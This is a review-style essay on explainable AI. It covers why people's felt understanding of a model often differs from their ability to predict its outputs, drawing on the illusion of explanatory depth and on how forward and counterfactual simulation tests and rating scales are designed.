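# Felt understanding and predictive success in human evaluations of neural network explanations

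## Feeling that one understands a model, and being able to predict it

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) develops ways to show people why an AI system produced a particular output. Researchers evaluate these methods by asking people whether they understand the system, or by testing whether they can predict what it will do on new cases. The two measures often give different results. People who have seen an explanation tend to report that they understand the system better, but many predict its behaviour hardly better than before.

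In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021), 107 people recruited online, most of them without practical knowledge of AI, played the part of private lenders. Each participant saw a table of sixteen loan requests with a computer's estimate of the risk that each borrower would default. The researchers shaded a cell red if that fact about the applicant had raised the estimate and blue if it had lowered it. For one applicant, having three or more dependents took seven percentage points off a starting value of 32%. Participants rated their understanding at 4.33 on a seven-point scale before they saw any shading and 4.75 afterward. They then answered eight questions about what the model would predict and got 2.66 right on average, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. After they saw their scores, their average rating fell to 3.64, below the rating they gave before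 seeing any shading.

That study used a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer, rather than a neural network. People have had as much trouble predicting text classifiers, which sort passages into categories. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit example texts and see how the classifier's prediction and its explanation changed. Afterwards they predicted its outputs on unseen texts only slightly better than chance, and seeing explanations made no difference. This held even for linear models, which add up a score for each word and are regarded by many researchers as understandable without help.

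### What people are shown

A neural network applies many steps of simple arithmetic to a list of numbers that represent, for example, a photograph, a sentence or a loan application. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function and passes the outcome to the next layer, until the last layer produces an output. Programmers write the code for this arithmetic, which can be short, but a training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples to reduce the network's errors. The code is therefore the same whether the network has learned to grade loans well, badly or by some absurd shortcut.

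An explanation is *faithful* to the extent that it reflects what actually drives a model's output. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) points out that a network's raw weights are, by definition, a perfectly faithful account of it. People still cannot use the weights to work out what the network will do, so researchers produce smaller explanations that are easier to understand and accept that these leave things out.

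From here on, *explanation* means anything shown to a person to convey why or how a model behaves as it does. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes *feature attribution* as one of the most common kinds. It scores each part of the input by how much that part contributed to the output, and the scores are often drawn as a heatmap over the pixels or words. Other explanations are rules, human concepts that bear on the output, or counterfactuals, which describe a change to the input that would have changed the result. Language models can also explain their own answers in ordinary sentences, and researchers who study the internal parts of networks write descriptions of those parts.

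Many of these explanations are local, meaning that each concerns a single output. The lenders saw sixteen explanations, each for one applicant's score, and had to work out the general pattern themselves. One participant in a parallel session, thinking aloud, soon said that credit history tracked the prediction "without dependencies", then looked at more loan requests and found one that broke the rule.

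In the loan study, felt understanding and predictive success diverged. *Felt understanding* is a person's own sense, or rating, that they understand how a model works. *Predictive success* is how often a person correctly predicts a model's outputs on cases where they have not seen its answer. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) describes two standard tests of predictive success. In *forward simulation*, a person gets an input and must predict the model's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, a person sees the model's output for one input and must predict what it will output when that input is changed.

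The gap between felt understanding and predictive success extends beyond lenders. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies and found that explanations generally raised people's ratings of their own understanding but had mixed effects on tested understanding.

### Understanding as an ability

The question of whether understanding means the feeling or the ability to predict is older than XAI. In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, Ylikoski (2009) follows Wittgenstein in treating understanding as an ability, not a sensation or a moment of insight. On this view, someone who understands something knows the dependencies within it and can therefore draw correct conclusions about it, often about situations that have not occurred.

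Ylikoski describes three ways of showing that one has the ability. The most practical is control. A person who understands a machine knows what will happen if they intervene, can repair it when it fails and may be able to build another. The second is anticipation, since a person can still anticipate how a thing will behave when nobody can intervene. The third is explanation, which for Ylikoski means answering questions of the form "what if things had been different?" For the loan model, control would be changing an application so that the estimated risk falls, or correcting the model when it goes wrong. Anticipation would be forecasting the estimate for the next applicant. Explanation would be saying what the estimate would have been if this applicant had never missed a payment, and why.

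A person's understanding is deeper the wider the range of things they can control, the broader and more precise their predictions, and the more varied the questions they can answer. People also understand particular aspects of a thing. If one person understands a computer's software and another its hardware, it makes little sense to ask which of them understands "the computer" without saying which aspect is meant.

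Some philosophers instead define understanding as having a mental model of the thing understood. Ylikoski grants that a mental model may cause the ability, but argues that it cannot be the standard for understanding, because we judge whether someone's mental model is correct by what they can do. Experimenters can test understanding when it is judged by ability, which is a large part of the account's appeal for XAI. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, adapt the idea to AI systems and list six groups of abilities: recognising what an output means, assessing whether it is adequate, predicting, intervening, explaining and designing. In their running example of software that ranks job applicants, a rejected applicant needs to assess whether the ranking was fair, while a developer who wants to fix an unfair system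 must be able to intervene on it.

Ylikoski explicitly treats prediction as one criterion of understanding among several. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) instead define understanding an AI as a match between its mapping from inputs to outputs and the person's mental picture of that mapping, so someone who could predict every output would understand the model completely. The disagreement is about which what-if questions a person must be able to answer to understand a model. A perfect predictor can answer a question about inputs, such as "What if the applicant's income were lower?", but may be unable to answer one about the model's internals, such as "What if we removed this part of the network?" Speith and colleagues make the related point that a person can learn to predict a system purely by watching its inputs and outputs, whereas intervening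 usually requires knowing which variables to change.

Ylikoski distinguishes the ability from the sense of understanding, which is the feeling people have when something starts to make sense. He treats this feeling as a relative of the "feeling of knowing" that psychologists study in memory, and as a fallible sign of the ability. A person can have either one without the other. The feeling also tends to arrive all at once ("Now I got it!"), while the ability grows gradually.

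The feeling of understanding is still useful. Ylikoski borrows the psychologist Frank Keil's idea that people use it as a cue to stop looking. Understanding anything completely would take an enormous amount of time and might be impossible, so people need some signal, even an unreliable one, that they know enough to act. The feeling also gives them the confidence to try something, and its absence is a sensible reason to hold back. The pleasure of satisfied curiosity keeps them learning. The loan study is consistent with this. Participants could explore the shaded table for up to ten minutes, and the online group spent 3.8 minutes on average. People paid a fixed fee have other reasons to hurry, but these participants rated their understanding above the midpoint of the scale, so they had little reason to go on.

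### Four hard cases

If understanding is an ability and the feeling of understanding is a fallible sign of it, predictive success seems the natural thing to measure. Four kinds of people complicate that conclusion, some more than others.

In one group of an experiment by Baer and colleagues, nine of the 23 best predictors stated the wrong rule. They may have picked up a pattern they could not put into words. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, found that practice made people better at controlling a simulated system but no better at answering questions about it. Psychologists have since disputed whether this result shows two separate kinds of learning. Ylikoski's account allows for such tacit understanding, though he adds that scientists must also be able to state the principles they rely on.

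A person may predict a model well because they hold a false belief about it that happens to work on the test cases. For example, a loan model might go by past defaults while a user thinks it goes by age. If the test applicants with past defaults are mostly young and the others mostly older, the user will score well, but will go wrong on an older applicant with past defaults. A prediction score is therefore evidence only for the range of cases it covers, and the informative cases are those where the true rule and its plausible rivals give different predictions. Block and Ragan (2020), in *Micro-entries*, call prediction a meaningful and concrete measure, but warn that simple prediction tasks may not show whether a user knows why the result will occur. They suggest asking for a confidence rating and a written explanation with each prediction.

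The reverse case is a person who can state the right rule but cannot apply it. Berry and Broadbent also saw something like this. Verbal instruction improved people's answers about the system but did not improve their control of it unless they also talked through what they were doing as they did it. On the ability account, a rule that a person can recite but not use is clearly closer to a memorised sentence than to understanding.

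But a poor prediction score can have causes other than a lack of understanding. Baer and colleagues' simulated classifier sorted curves by whether a particular stretch held a peak or a valley, and a heatmap marked the stretch. For one group, the researchers shifted the heatmap slightly so that it covered only 85% of the right place. Seventeen people in that group named the rule, but nine of them correctly predicted fewer than 80% of the outputs. Some may have known what to look for but looked partly in the wrong place. The researchers also note that a passing mention of "peaks" could earn credit for the rule without full understanding. An engineer can likewise know how a network turns weights and inputs into an output but be unable to predict that output because the calculation is too long. Low predictive success shows that a person cannot anticipate the model with the information and time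 available, which is usually what matters in practice, but it does not show why.

The strongest objection to taking prediction scores at face value is that a person who knows nothing about a model can score well by answering sensibly. If a network labels 95 photographs in 100 correctly, anyone who can label all of them and assumes the network can too will predict 95 of its outputs. Yang and colleagues argue that, without an explanation, people expect an AI to decide as they would themselves. A mathematical model of users built on that assumption tracked participants' predictions closely, with a correlation of 0.86 across images. The AI was ResNet-50, a neural network that classifies photographs, and the researchers had chosen 89 pictures, of which it got 59 wrong. Participants picked between the true label and one alternative, so a person who always picked the true label would have matched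 the network on only 30 of the 89, well below chance, although the same strategy scores highly on ordinary pictures.

Experimenters have found several ways to keep such guessing from being mistaken for understanding. One is to balance the test, as in *Sequential Explanations with Mental Model-Based Policies* (2020), where each set of twelve images contained three for every category the classifier could choose, so that recognising what was in the picture was not enough. Another is to measure what people can predict before they see any explanation. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) told participants to predict the answer of a "robot" (in fact a language model) rather than give their own opinion, in one phase without explanations and another with them. The difference in accuracy between the phases is the *simulation gain*, and common sense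 should contribute about equally to each phase. The instruction alone is a weaker safeguard, because people who know nothing else about the robot have little to go on except their own opinion.

People can often predict a model's output by guessing the sensible answer, because the model often gives it. But this requires no knowledge of the model, and it fails when the model errs, which is when a lender or a doctor most needs warning.

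The last person understands the model but feels unsure. Ylikoski expects such people to exist because a perfectly calibrated sense of understanding would be surprising, and he cites research on implicit learning in which people acquired knowledge without feeling that they had. A prediction test measures this person's understanding better than any rating could, because they get the answers right, but it doesn't measure the effects of their doubt. Someone who does not trust their own grasp of a model may keep studying it long after they know enough, or may defer to an output they had good reason to reject. So felt understanding is still worth measuring, even though it is a poor measure of ability, because it affects whether people use the ability they have.

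The first question is about users, such as crowd workers given a shaded table or people reading a chatbot's account of its own answer. When an explanation makes them feel that they understand a model, how much better do they predict its behaviour, and what closes the gap between the feeling and the predictions? The second is about researchers who study networks from the inside and who, if Ylikoski is right about scientists, are prone to the same error. They describe *internal features*, patterns of activity that they treat as standing for one thing, and write *mechanism accounts*, step-by-step descriptions of the computation behind a behaviour. When such an account seems right to its author, does it also predict what the network does on *held-out cases*, the inputs not used to form it?

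## The illusion of explanatory depth

The *illusion of explanatory depth* is people's tendency to overrate how well they can explain a mechanism until they have to explain it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, psychologists at Yale University, named it in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), which reports twelve studies of how well people judge their own knowledge. They began with everyday devices such as zippers and can openers. Chromik and colleagues later adapted the design for their loan study, in which participants answered prediction questions instead of writing an explanation.

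### Rating, explaining and rating again

In the first study, Rozenblit and Keil began by teaching sixteen Yale students a seven-point scale, from 1 for shallow understanding to 7 for an expert's deep understanding. They used a crossbow and a GPS receiver to illustrate shallow, partial and deep understanding. Roughly, a shallow understanding of a crossbow is knowing that it shoots bolts, and a deep one includes being able to explain how the trigger holds the string back and releases it. Without this training, a drop in someone's rating from 5 to 3 might reflect only a change in how they interpreted the scale.

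*Understanding, fast and shallow*, a 2024 study of individual differences in the illusion, describes the next steps. Participants rated how well they understood 48 items, wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them in which each step had to cause the next, and rated those four again. They then answered a question that only someone who knew the mechanism could get right. For example, when Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) repeated the procedure in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, they asked how pulling the handle of a manual air pump makes air enter the chamber. After answering, participants gave a third rating. Finally, they read a short expert explanation and rated how well they had understood the device before reading, now that they could see what a full answer contained, and how well they understood it after reading.

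Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. Their ratings rose again after they read the expert's text, so boredom or growing caution alone does not explain the drop. Warning participants about the test made the drop smaller but did not eliminate it, which suggests that careless initial ratings were only part of the cause.

All five ratings are self-ratings, so the design compares feelings of understanding and doesn't measure what people know. The later, lower rating is taken as the more accurate one, which is reasonable because by then people have their own attempt to judge from. In *The Science of Cycology*, Rebecca Lawson (2006) tested knowledge directly by asking people about the basic design of a bicycle. She found frequent and serious mistakes, such as the belief that the chain runs around both wheels, which would make the bicycle almost impossible to steer.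 Cycling experts made fewer errors but still made some.

### Devices, facts, recipes and films

Rozenblit and Keil's first six studies established the illusion for explanatory knowledge. The next four compared explanatory knowledge with other kinds of knowledge, and the last two examined the sources of people's initial confidence and overconfidence.

For the comparison, the researchers asked about facts, such as national capitals, stories, such as the plots of films, and procedures, such as how to cook pasta or make an international phone call. When people had to produce what they knew, their ratings of their knowledge fell much less for facts and stories than for devices, and hardly changed for procedures. People therefore overrated their understanding of devices much more than their knowledge in the other three areas.

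Children show the same pattern by second grade. In *Knowing the Limits of One's Understanding*, Candice Mills and Keil (2004) studied children in kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade. The second and fourth graders lowered their ratings of how well they understood devices after trying to explain them, but did not lower their ratings for procedures. The kindergartners showed no clear illusion for devices, but they may still have judged their understanding poorly, because five-year-olds may not notice when their explanations fail.

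The result for procedures has held up better than the result for stories. *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a 2024 thesis from the University of Waterloo, reports a series of preregistered experiments in which participants again showed no illusion for common procedures but did show one for the plots of familiar films. So the illusion may not be limited to mechanisms. People may also overestimate how well they understand a plot, which has causes and consequences too, and discover this when they try to tell it in order.

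### Four causes

Rozenblit and Keil proposed four reasons why people overrate their knowledge of mechanisms in particular.

People mistake what they can see in an object for knowledge they have in their heads. Someone looking at a bicycle can work out how the pedals drive the back wheel by following the chain. After doing this easily many times, they assume they have a mental picture of the arrangement, when they were mostly reading it off the bicycle. In support of this explanation, Rozenblit and Keil found the illusion strongest for devices with visible workings, which people can explain by looking at them. People in Lawson's study also made fewer errors when a real bicycle stood in front of them. Earlier vision research had found a similar mistake, in which people miss large changes between two views of a scene but greatly overestimate how many they would notice.

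People also mistake knowing what a part does for knowing how it works. Most adults know that pressing a toilet's handle empties the bowl and refills the tank, but far fewer could explain how the bowl empties. In many toilets, the handle lifts a valve that lets water rush from the tank into the bowl. The rising water spills over a bend in the pipe behind the bowl, and as it falls, it pulls the rest of the bowl's contents after it. Knowing what the handle does is real and useful knowledge, but it gives people a sense of insight that they mistake for an understanding of the mechanism.

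Another cause is that people do not know what a complete explanation would look like. Someone can check whether they know the capital of Peru by trying to recall its name, and a recipe is complete once it reaches the cooked dish. An explanation of a car engine has no such end. One person can feel finished at "the petrol burns and pushes the pistons", another after going on to the valves and the spark, and a chemist only after explaining why petrol burns at all.

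Finally, people rarely have to explain how things work. They learn how well they remember films and recipes when they retell a film to friends who ask questions, or cook a meal that succeeds or fails. But hardly anyone asks them how a zipper works, so they can overestimate their knowledge of such things for decades without finding out.

Each cause fits the contrast between devices and other kinds of knowledge, so the contrast cannot show which cause matters most. Visible parts have the most direct support, from the comparison among devices and from Lawson's bicycle study. Later experiments have looked most closely at the confusion of what a device does with how it works, and their results raise a question about what the first rating measures.

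### Which question did people answer?

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz noticed that Rozenblit and Keil asked people "how well you feel you understand" each device, and then asked them to explain its physical workings. A participant could reasonably take the first question to be about what a zipper is for and how to use it. In that case the first rating may be accurate, and the later rating would be lower because the participant was then rating a different kind of understanding.

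To test this, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz had 83 undergraduates at Binghamton University rate their understanding of fifteen objects. Some rated their general understanding, as in the original study, while others rated how deeply they understood the objects' physical and mechanical workings. All received the same training on the scale and later explained a zipper and a manual air pump. The researchers measured the illusion as the rating after the diagnostic question minus the first rating.

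Students who had rated the workings from the start showed a smaller fall. The two groups differed by 0.52 standard deviations for the zipper and 0.73 for the pump, both medium-sized effects by the usual conventions. The researchers conclude that the illusion disappeared for the pump. They also report a difference of 0.60 for the two devices together, but that analysis appears to count each student's two devices as separate observations, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The separate figures for each device are safer to rely on.

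They also suspected that people know more about a device than they manage to write down, and that comparing it with similar things would bring that knowledge out. So before explaining, some students listed close relatives of each object and said how they were alike and how they differed. For the zipper they listed buttons, Velcro and staples, which all "hold things together", but they seldom said how. The comparisons did not help, and the illusion was larger in this group. They may have shown the students how much there was to know, or the harder task may have lowered the students' opinion of themselves. No independent judge graded the explanations, so we cannot tell which from this experiment.

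*Types of Cognitive Content* thus leaves two readings of the first rating. Either people answer a reasonable question correctly, and there is little illusion to explain, or they swap a hard question for an easy one without noticing. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, a 2024 study, leans towards the second. It describes the swap as attribute substitution, psychologists' term for answering a simpler question in place of the one asked. Ordinary English encourages this. Someone pairing a phone with a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio. People carry the same habit over to the rating scale, and their ratings fall when the question names the mechanism.

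The second reading fits the evidence better. All of Silk-Eglit and Kurtz's students had just seen examples of shallow and deep understanding, and those who rated "general" understanding still gave higher scores. For the zipper, some of the illusion remained even when the question was about how it works. But the challenge does change what the illusion is. People are more often wrong about which kind of understanding they have than about having any knowledge at all. In Ylikoski's terms, an ordinary toilet user understands one aspect of the device, its operation, and can predict that pressing the handle will empty the bowl, but not what would happen if the valve in the tank failed to close. A single rating does not separate those two abilities.

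### General overconfidence and the Dunning–Kruger effect

Rozenblit and Keil's main evidence that the illusion is more than general overconfidence is that most of their participants overrated their knowledge of locks more readily than their knowledge of capitals and recipes. A generally overconfident person would overrate all three equally readily.

A sense of power also affects the illusion and general overconfidence differently. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) reports three preregistered studies, with 607 people in total, that either manipulated or measured people's sense of power. Feeling powerful is supposed to make people think more abstractly, and earlier work had traced the illusion to abstract thinking, so the researchers looked for a larger illusion among people who felt powerful. They found the illusion for devices, but power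 had only a small effect on it, while it raised people's general overconfidence. This suggests that the illusion is not just overconfidence applied to devices, since the two should then have risen together.

The Dunning–Kruger effect differs from the illusion of explanatory depth. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Justin Kruger and David Dunning (1999) tested people on skills such as logic and grammar and asked them how well they had done compared with others. Those in the bottom quarter scored on average at the 12th percentile but placed themselves at about the 62nd. Researchers measure this effect against test scores, and it is largest among the least skilled. The illusion of explanatory depth concerns knowledge of mechanisms rather than skill, and it also appears in experts. Researchers measure it by comparing each person's self-ratings a few minutes apart.

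*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, suggests that the illusion of explanatory depth may contribute to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which unskilled people overrate their abilities. It also notes that part of the Dunning–Kruger effect is regression to the mean, although researchers dispute how much. Some people score in the bottom group because of bad luck, and their estimates look inflated because they reflect their usual performance. The standard test of the illusion of explanatory depth is less exposed to this problem because the researchers choose which devices people explain. If they chose the devices each person had rated highest, ratings would fall somewhat even without the illusion.

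### What explaining does to confidence

Rozenblit and Keil think ratings fall because people discover gaps in their knowledge of a device when they explain it. Two findings support a special role for explaining. Other psychologists have found that people lower their ratings after writing an explanation, but not after merely thinking about the subject. People who judge their own explanation to be missing large pieces lower their ratings the most.

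*Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach et al., 2013) reports further evidence from politics. People who had to explain in detail how a complex policy would work rated their understanding lower afterward and took more moderate positions. People who listed reasons for their view did neither. Listing reasons does not require people to trace a causal chain, so it gives them no occasion to notice gaps in their understanding. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (Crawford and Ruscio, 2021) reports repeating the experiments with larger samples. Participants again reported less understanding after explaining, but their political positions did not become more moderate.

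The Waterloo thesis raises a harder problem for Rozenblit and Keil's account. If people find gaps in their knowledge one device at a time, explaining a zipper should change only how well they think they understand zippers. But across six preregistered experiments and a reanalysis of existing data, participants who explained one thing also lowered their ratings of how well they understood things they had not explained. After explaining helicopters or zippers, for example, they thought they knew less about speedometers, even though nobody had shown them a gap in that knowledge.

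One could rescue the original account by supposing that people generalise. Someone who expected to be able to explain a zipper and then failed has good reason to doubt their other ratings too. The thesis contains some evidence on this. It used ChatGPT to grade people's explanations and compared the grades with their initial ratings. For the items people had explained, those who had overrated themselves most also lowered their ratings most. For the items they had not explained, there was no such link, so their doubt about those items was indiscriminate.

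The thesis concludes that failing to explain something makes people temporarily recognise the gaps in their knowledge of it and also makes them feel less knowledgeable about most other things. The original design cannot separate these effects because participants re-rated only the devices they had explained. Their ratings recovered after they read the expert's text, but that would be expected whichever effect had lowered them. To separate the effects, an experimenter also needs a second rating of items that nobody had to explain.

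The thesis also reports that participants showed no illusion when the experiment included common procedures alongside the devices. Perhaps doing well on the procedures restored the confidence they had lost on the devices, or perhaps the easy items changed how they used the rating scale. On either explanation, the size of the fall in ratings depends on the set of questions as well as on the person's knowledge of the device.

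A person may therefore lower their rating after a failed test without having learned what they were wrong about. Participants in the loan study lowered their ratings after seeing their scores, but the ratings alone do not show whether each participant had realised which loan applicants they had misjudged or simply felt less able.

### When a chatbot gives the explanation

Earlier research found that searching online for explanations increases the illusion. One possible reason, according to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, is that people feel they already know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI. As with the bicycle, they mistake information within easy reach for their own knowledge. The essay adds that people may overestimate a source's knowledge or take a shallow explanation for a deep one, and it predicts that these illusions will grow as answers become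 easier to get.

Psychologists have started to test this illusion with chatbots, for example in *ChatGPT and the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* (Elsayed and Verheyen, 2024). *Overconfidence without Understanding*, a study of 102 university students, separates the effect of using a chatbot from the effect of receiving the text it supplies. All the students predicted how well they could explain the answers to four questions. Before predicting, one group put the questions to a custom version of ChatGPT, which returned answers that the researchers had checked in advance. A second group received the same texts without the chatbot, and a third received nothing. The students then wrote their explanations and rated them.

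The students who had used the chatbot showed the largest gap between their predictions and their later ratings of their own explanations. Their explanations were also less accurate than those of students who had read the same texts without it, both in human grading and on automatic measures such as length, variety of vocabulary and similarity of meaning. Modesty in the later ratings therefore cannot fully explain the larger gap.

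Because both groups had the same texts, the difference must come from how the students received them. Asking a chatbot a question and getting an answer may feel more like working something out, or students may read a chatbot's reply less closely than a page they have been handed. The results do not show which explanation is right. The study was also small, with about 34 students per group if the groups were equal. The students wrote soon after reading, so the study cannot show whether the disadvantage lasts or whether people who use chatbots every day learn to correct for it.

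These students overrated their understanding of the topics they had asked about. They were not judging the chatbot. Someone could explain all four topics perfectly and still be unable to predict ChatGPT's answer to a fifth question, or when it would get one wrong.

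## How the feeling and the ability are measured and compared

Rozenblit and Keil measured the illusion of explanatory depth by comparing people's ratings of their own understanding at different times. Researchers who explain AI models can also compare a person's rating with their score on a prediction test. Both measurements are easy to get wrong, because a rating may not capture the feeling the researcher meant to measure, and a person can score well on the test without having learned anything from the explanation.

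### Ratings of understanding

The simplest way to measure felt understanding is to ask people about it. Rong and colleagues found that several experimenters had asked participants how much they agreed with a single statement, such as "I understand this decision algorithm". Other experimenters ask people to rate the explanation instead. Participants in *Evaluating Explainable AI* rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed them why the system had produced its output, whether or not that output was correct. The two kinds of rating are not interchangeable, because a person can find the reason for one output clear and still feel that they do not understand the model.

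*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) replaced the single question with a questionnaire, the *Explanation Satisfaction Scale*. The paper defines satisfaction as the degree to which users feel they understand the system, which makes the scale a measure of felt understanding. Users rate their agreement with eight statements from 1 to 5. One is about whether they understand how the system works. The others are about whether the explanation is satisfying, detailed and complete, helps them use the system, serves their goals, and shows how accurate the system is and when to trust it. Someone who found the explanation useful but did not feel they understood the system can therefore still have a high total.

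The evidence behind the scale is thin. Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of XAI researchers whether each of nine draft statements was essential, useful or unnecessary, and dropped one that many found confusing. They report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86. This statistic approaches 1 when people who score one item highly tend to score the others highly too. But they seem to have calculated it from those 35 people's judgements of the statements, not from users' satisfaction with any explanation. Eight volunteers then used the scale to rate good and deliberately poor explanations of things such as cruise control and hurricane forecasting. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the poor ones 30, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Eight statements worth at most 5 points each can total only 40, so the volunteers must have used a different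 version of the scale or a different scoring method.

Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid. Baer and colleagues, who adapted five of its statements for their own experiment, argue more convincingly that the scale is widely used but lacks psychometric validation, meaning statistical checks that a questionnaire gives consistent answers and measures what it should.

The scale for *subjective information processing awareness* (SIPA) has a firmer statistical basis. SIPA is how far users feel that a system lets them perceive, understand and predict what it does with information. The idea comes from research on automation, where *situation awareness* means a person's grasp of what is happening around them and what will happen next. The scale has two statements each on the system's transparency, understandability and predictability. Users score each statement from 1 to 6, and researchers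 average the scores. *Evaluation of a Scale to Assess Subjective Information Processing Awareness* (Schrills, Sieger and colleagues, 2024) reports responses from 317 users of Germany's Covid contact-tracing app and 230 users of the music service Spotify, who had just used it to build a station from a song they chose. Cronbach's alpha was 0.93 for the app and 0.91 for Spotify.

Consistent answers can still be sensitive to wording. The Spotify users also filled in a plain-language version of the scale, and the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.52, although the researchers had written both to measure the same feeling. Scores on the plain version also rose with how much people liked technology in general, while the original showed no statistically reliable link. Schrills and colleagues suspect that the plain statements, several of which begin with "I", led people to rate themselves as well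 as the system. They did not test whether users could predict what either system would do, but they recommend comparing SIPA scores with performance to find people who misjudge their own awareness.

If wording matters this much in a tested questionnaire, an untested single question is riskier, because the effect of its wording is unknown. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) built a six-statement scale for how predictable a system feels. They explain in *Perceived System Predictability* that researchers can't observe a feeling directly, so they judge a question partly by how closely its answers follow answers to other questions on the same subject. A single question allows no such comparison, so it may be a good question, but the researcher has no evidence that it is. People also use the numbers differently. In interviews, some participants explained that they felt neutral but chose 5 on a seven-point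 scale, where the midpoint is 4.

### Tests of prediction

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that researchers largely judged whether people could understand a model by the principle "you'll know it when you see it". The experiments they proposed instead included forward and counterfactual simulation. In their version of the counterfactual test, a person gets an input, the model's output and an explanation, and must say what would have to change for the model to produce a different output that the experimenter names.

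Later researchers changed counterfactual simulation. *Evaluating Explainable AI* gave participants an altered input and asked them to predict the new output, because inventing alterations takes people more work. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the term in this newer sense, while Rong and colleagues use it for the original task. With a loan model, participants in the original task would say what could bring an applicant's estimated risk from 30% to below 20%. In the newer task, they would say what the estimate would be if the applicant had no debts. The original task comes closer to what Ylikoski calls control, but the newer one is easier to score because each question has one right answer.

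Rong and colleagues also describe *relative simulation*, in which a person sees several inputs and predicts which one the model will score highest. For example, the person might predict which of three loan applicants the model will rate as the greatest risk. This suits models that output a number nobody could guess exactly, but it is a less demanding test, because a person can rank the applicants correctly while misjudging every score by twenty points.

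Rong and colleagues cite a caution from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton that simulation is a reasonable test only if the model is simple enough for a person to grasp. For more complex models, researchers need narrower, easier tasks, such as naming the features a model uses, saying whether raising one feature will raise the output, or predicting when the model will be wrong.

### Three traps

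A person who correctly predicts 70% of a model's outputs after seeing an explanation might have done as well without it. Scoring above chance does not show that the explanation helped, because people can also use common sense and what they learned from examples of the model's outputs. In the forward test in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, guessing would have given 50%, but participants averaged about 70% before they saw any explanation.

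The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The models were small neural networks that predicted either whether a film review was positive or whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. To set the baseline, participants studied sixteen examples of a network's predictions without explanations, then predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same sixteen examples with explanations and predicted the network's output on the same new inputs again.

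Any improvement could come partly from seeing the examples and test questions a second time, though the researchers attribute it to the explanations. A separate group that studied the examples twice without explanations would show how much the extra practice helped, but it would require more participants.

Everyone in Baer and colleagues' study saw heatmaps, so there was no comparison group without explanations. People whose heatmaps were the furthest out of place predicted the simulated classifier's output hardly better than chance. The researchers acknowledge they cannot tell whether these heatmaps were merely useless or drew attention away from the right part of the curve.

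A prediction test can also go wrong when the explanation contains the answer. LIME, a common feature attribution method, approximates a complex model near one input with a simple weighted sum of features. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, the LIME display included the output that this sum predicted, so a person asked about the same input could have copied it. Language models' explanations of their own answers have the same problem. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* describes a model that was asked whether a monkey would outlive a human on average. The model's explanation compared the two lifespans and concluded that the monkey would not. Anyone who reads that explanation can report the model's answer without learning how the model handles other questions.

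Experimenters avoid this by holding back the answer to the case they ask about. The forward test in *Evaluating Explainable AI* used different inputs from the explained examples, and participants could not look back at the examples while predicting. Some found it hard to remember what they had learned, so the test also measured memory. In the counterfactual test, participants could read the explanation as they answered, but it was for the original input, not the altered one. Baer and colleagues showed a heatmap for every test curve, but it did not reveal whether the marked stretch was a peak or a valley, so participants still had to look at the curve.

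People may also answer from their own knowledge of the task. A baseline accounts for this, but if common sense already yields 95% accuracy, an explanation can add at most five points. *Evaluating Explainable AI* therefore used equal numbers of the network's true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, so that a participant who always gave the true label would match the network only half the time. Because the networks were right on more than 80% of ordinary cases, accuracy on this balanced test does not estimate how well people would predict them in everyday use.

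A more drastic remedy is to use a task that participants know nothing about beforehand. Baer and colleagues' curves had no labels on their axes, and their random wiggles were about as tall as the decisive peak or valley. Schuff and colleagues used a fictional system that sorted coloured shapes into classes A and B. Participants cannot guess from prior knowledge in such tasks, so they can reliably beat chance only by learning something about the system or its explanations. The tasks are less realistic, however, because they prevent people from combining an explanation with what they already know, as a radiologist can when reading a heatmap. Baer and colleagues did not even train a model, since they fixed each curve's class when they generated it.

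Language models answer questions about the ordinary world, so experimenters cannot easily exclude common sense. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* instead set rules for using it. Participants had to follow the model's explanation wherever it applied and use their own knowledge only to fill gaps. From the explanation that omnivores can use chopsticks, for example, they should infer that the model will answer yes when asked whether pigs can, since pigs are omnivores. If the explanation had no bearing on a question, they marked the question as unpredictable and it did not count. The researchers call the score on the remaining questions *simulation precision*:

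simulation precision = correct predictions ÷ questions the person judged predictable

An explanation that applies to very few questions can score highly on this measure, so they also measured how varied the predictable questions were. *Evaluating Explainable AI* avoided the problem by making people answer every question.

### Three numbers

The simulation gain shows whether an explanation made people better at predicting the model:

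simulation gain = average accuracy with the explanation − average accuracy without it

If participants predict 60% of outputs correctly without the explanation and 66% with it, the gain is 6 percentage points. Researchers need many answers to detect a gain that small. On a test of twenty yes-or-no questions, a person whose true accuracy is 70% will usually score between 60% and 80%, depending on luck.

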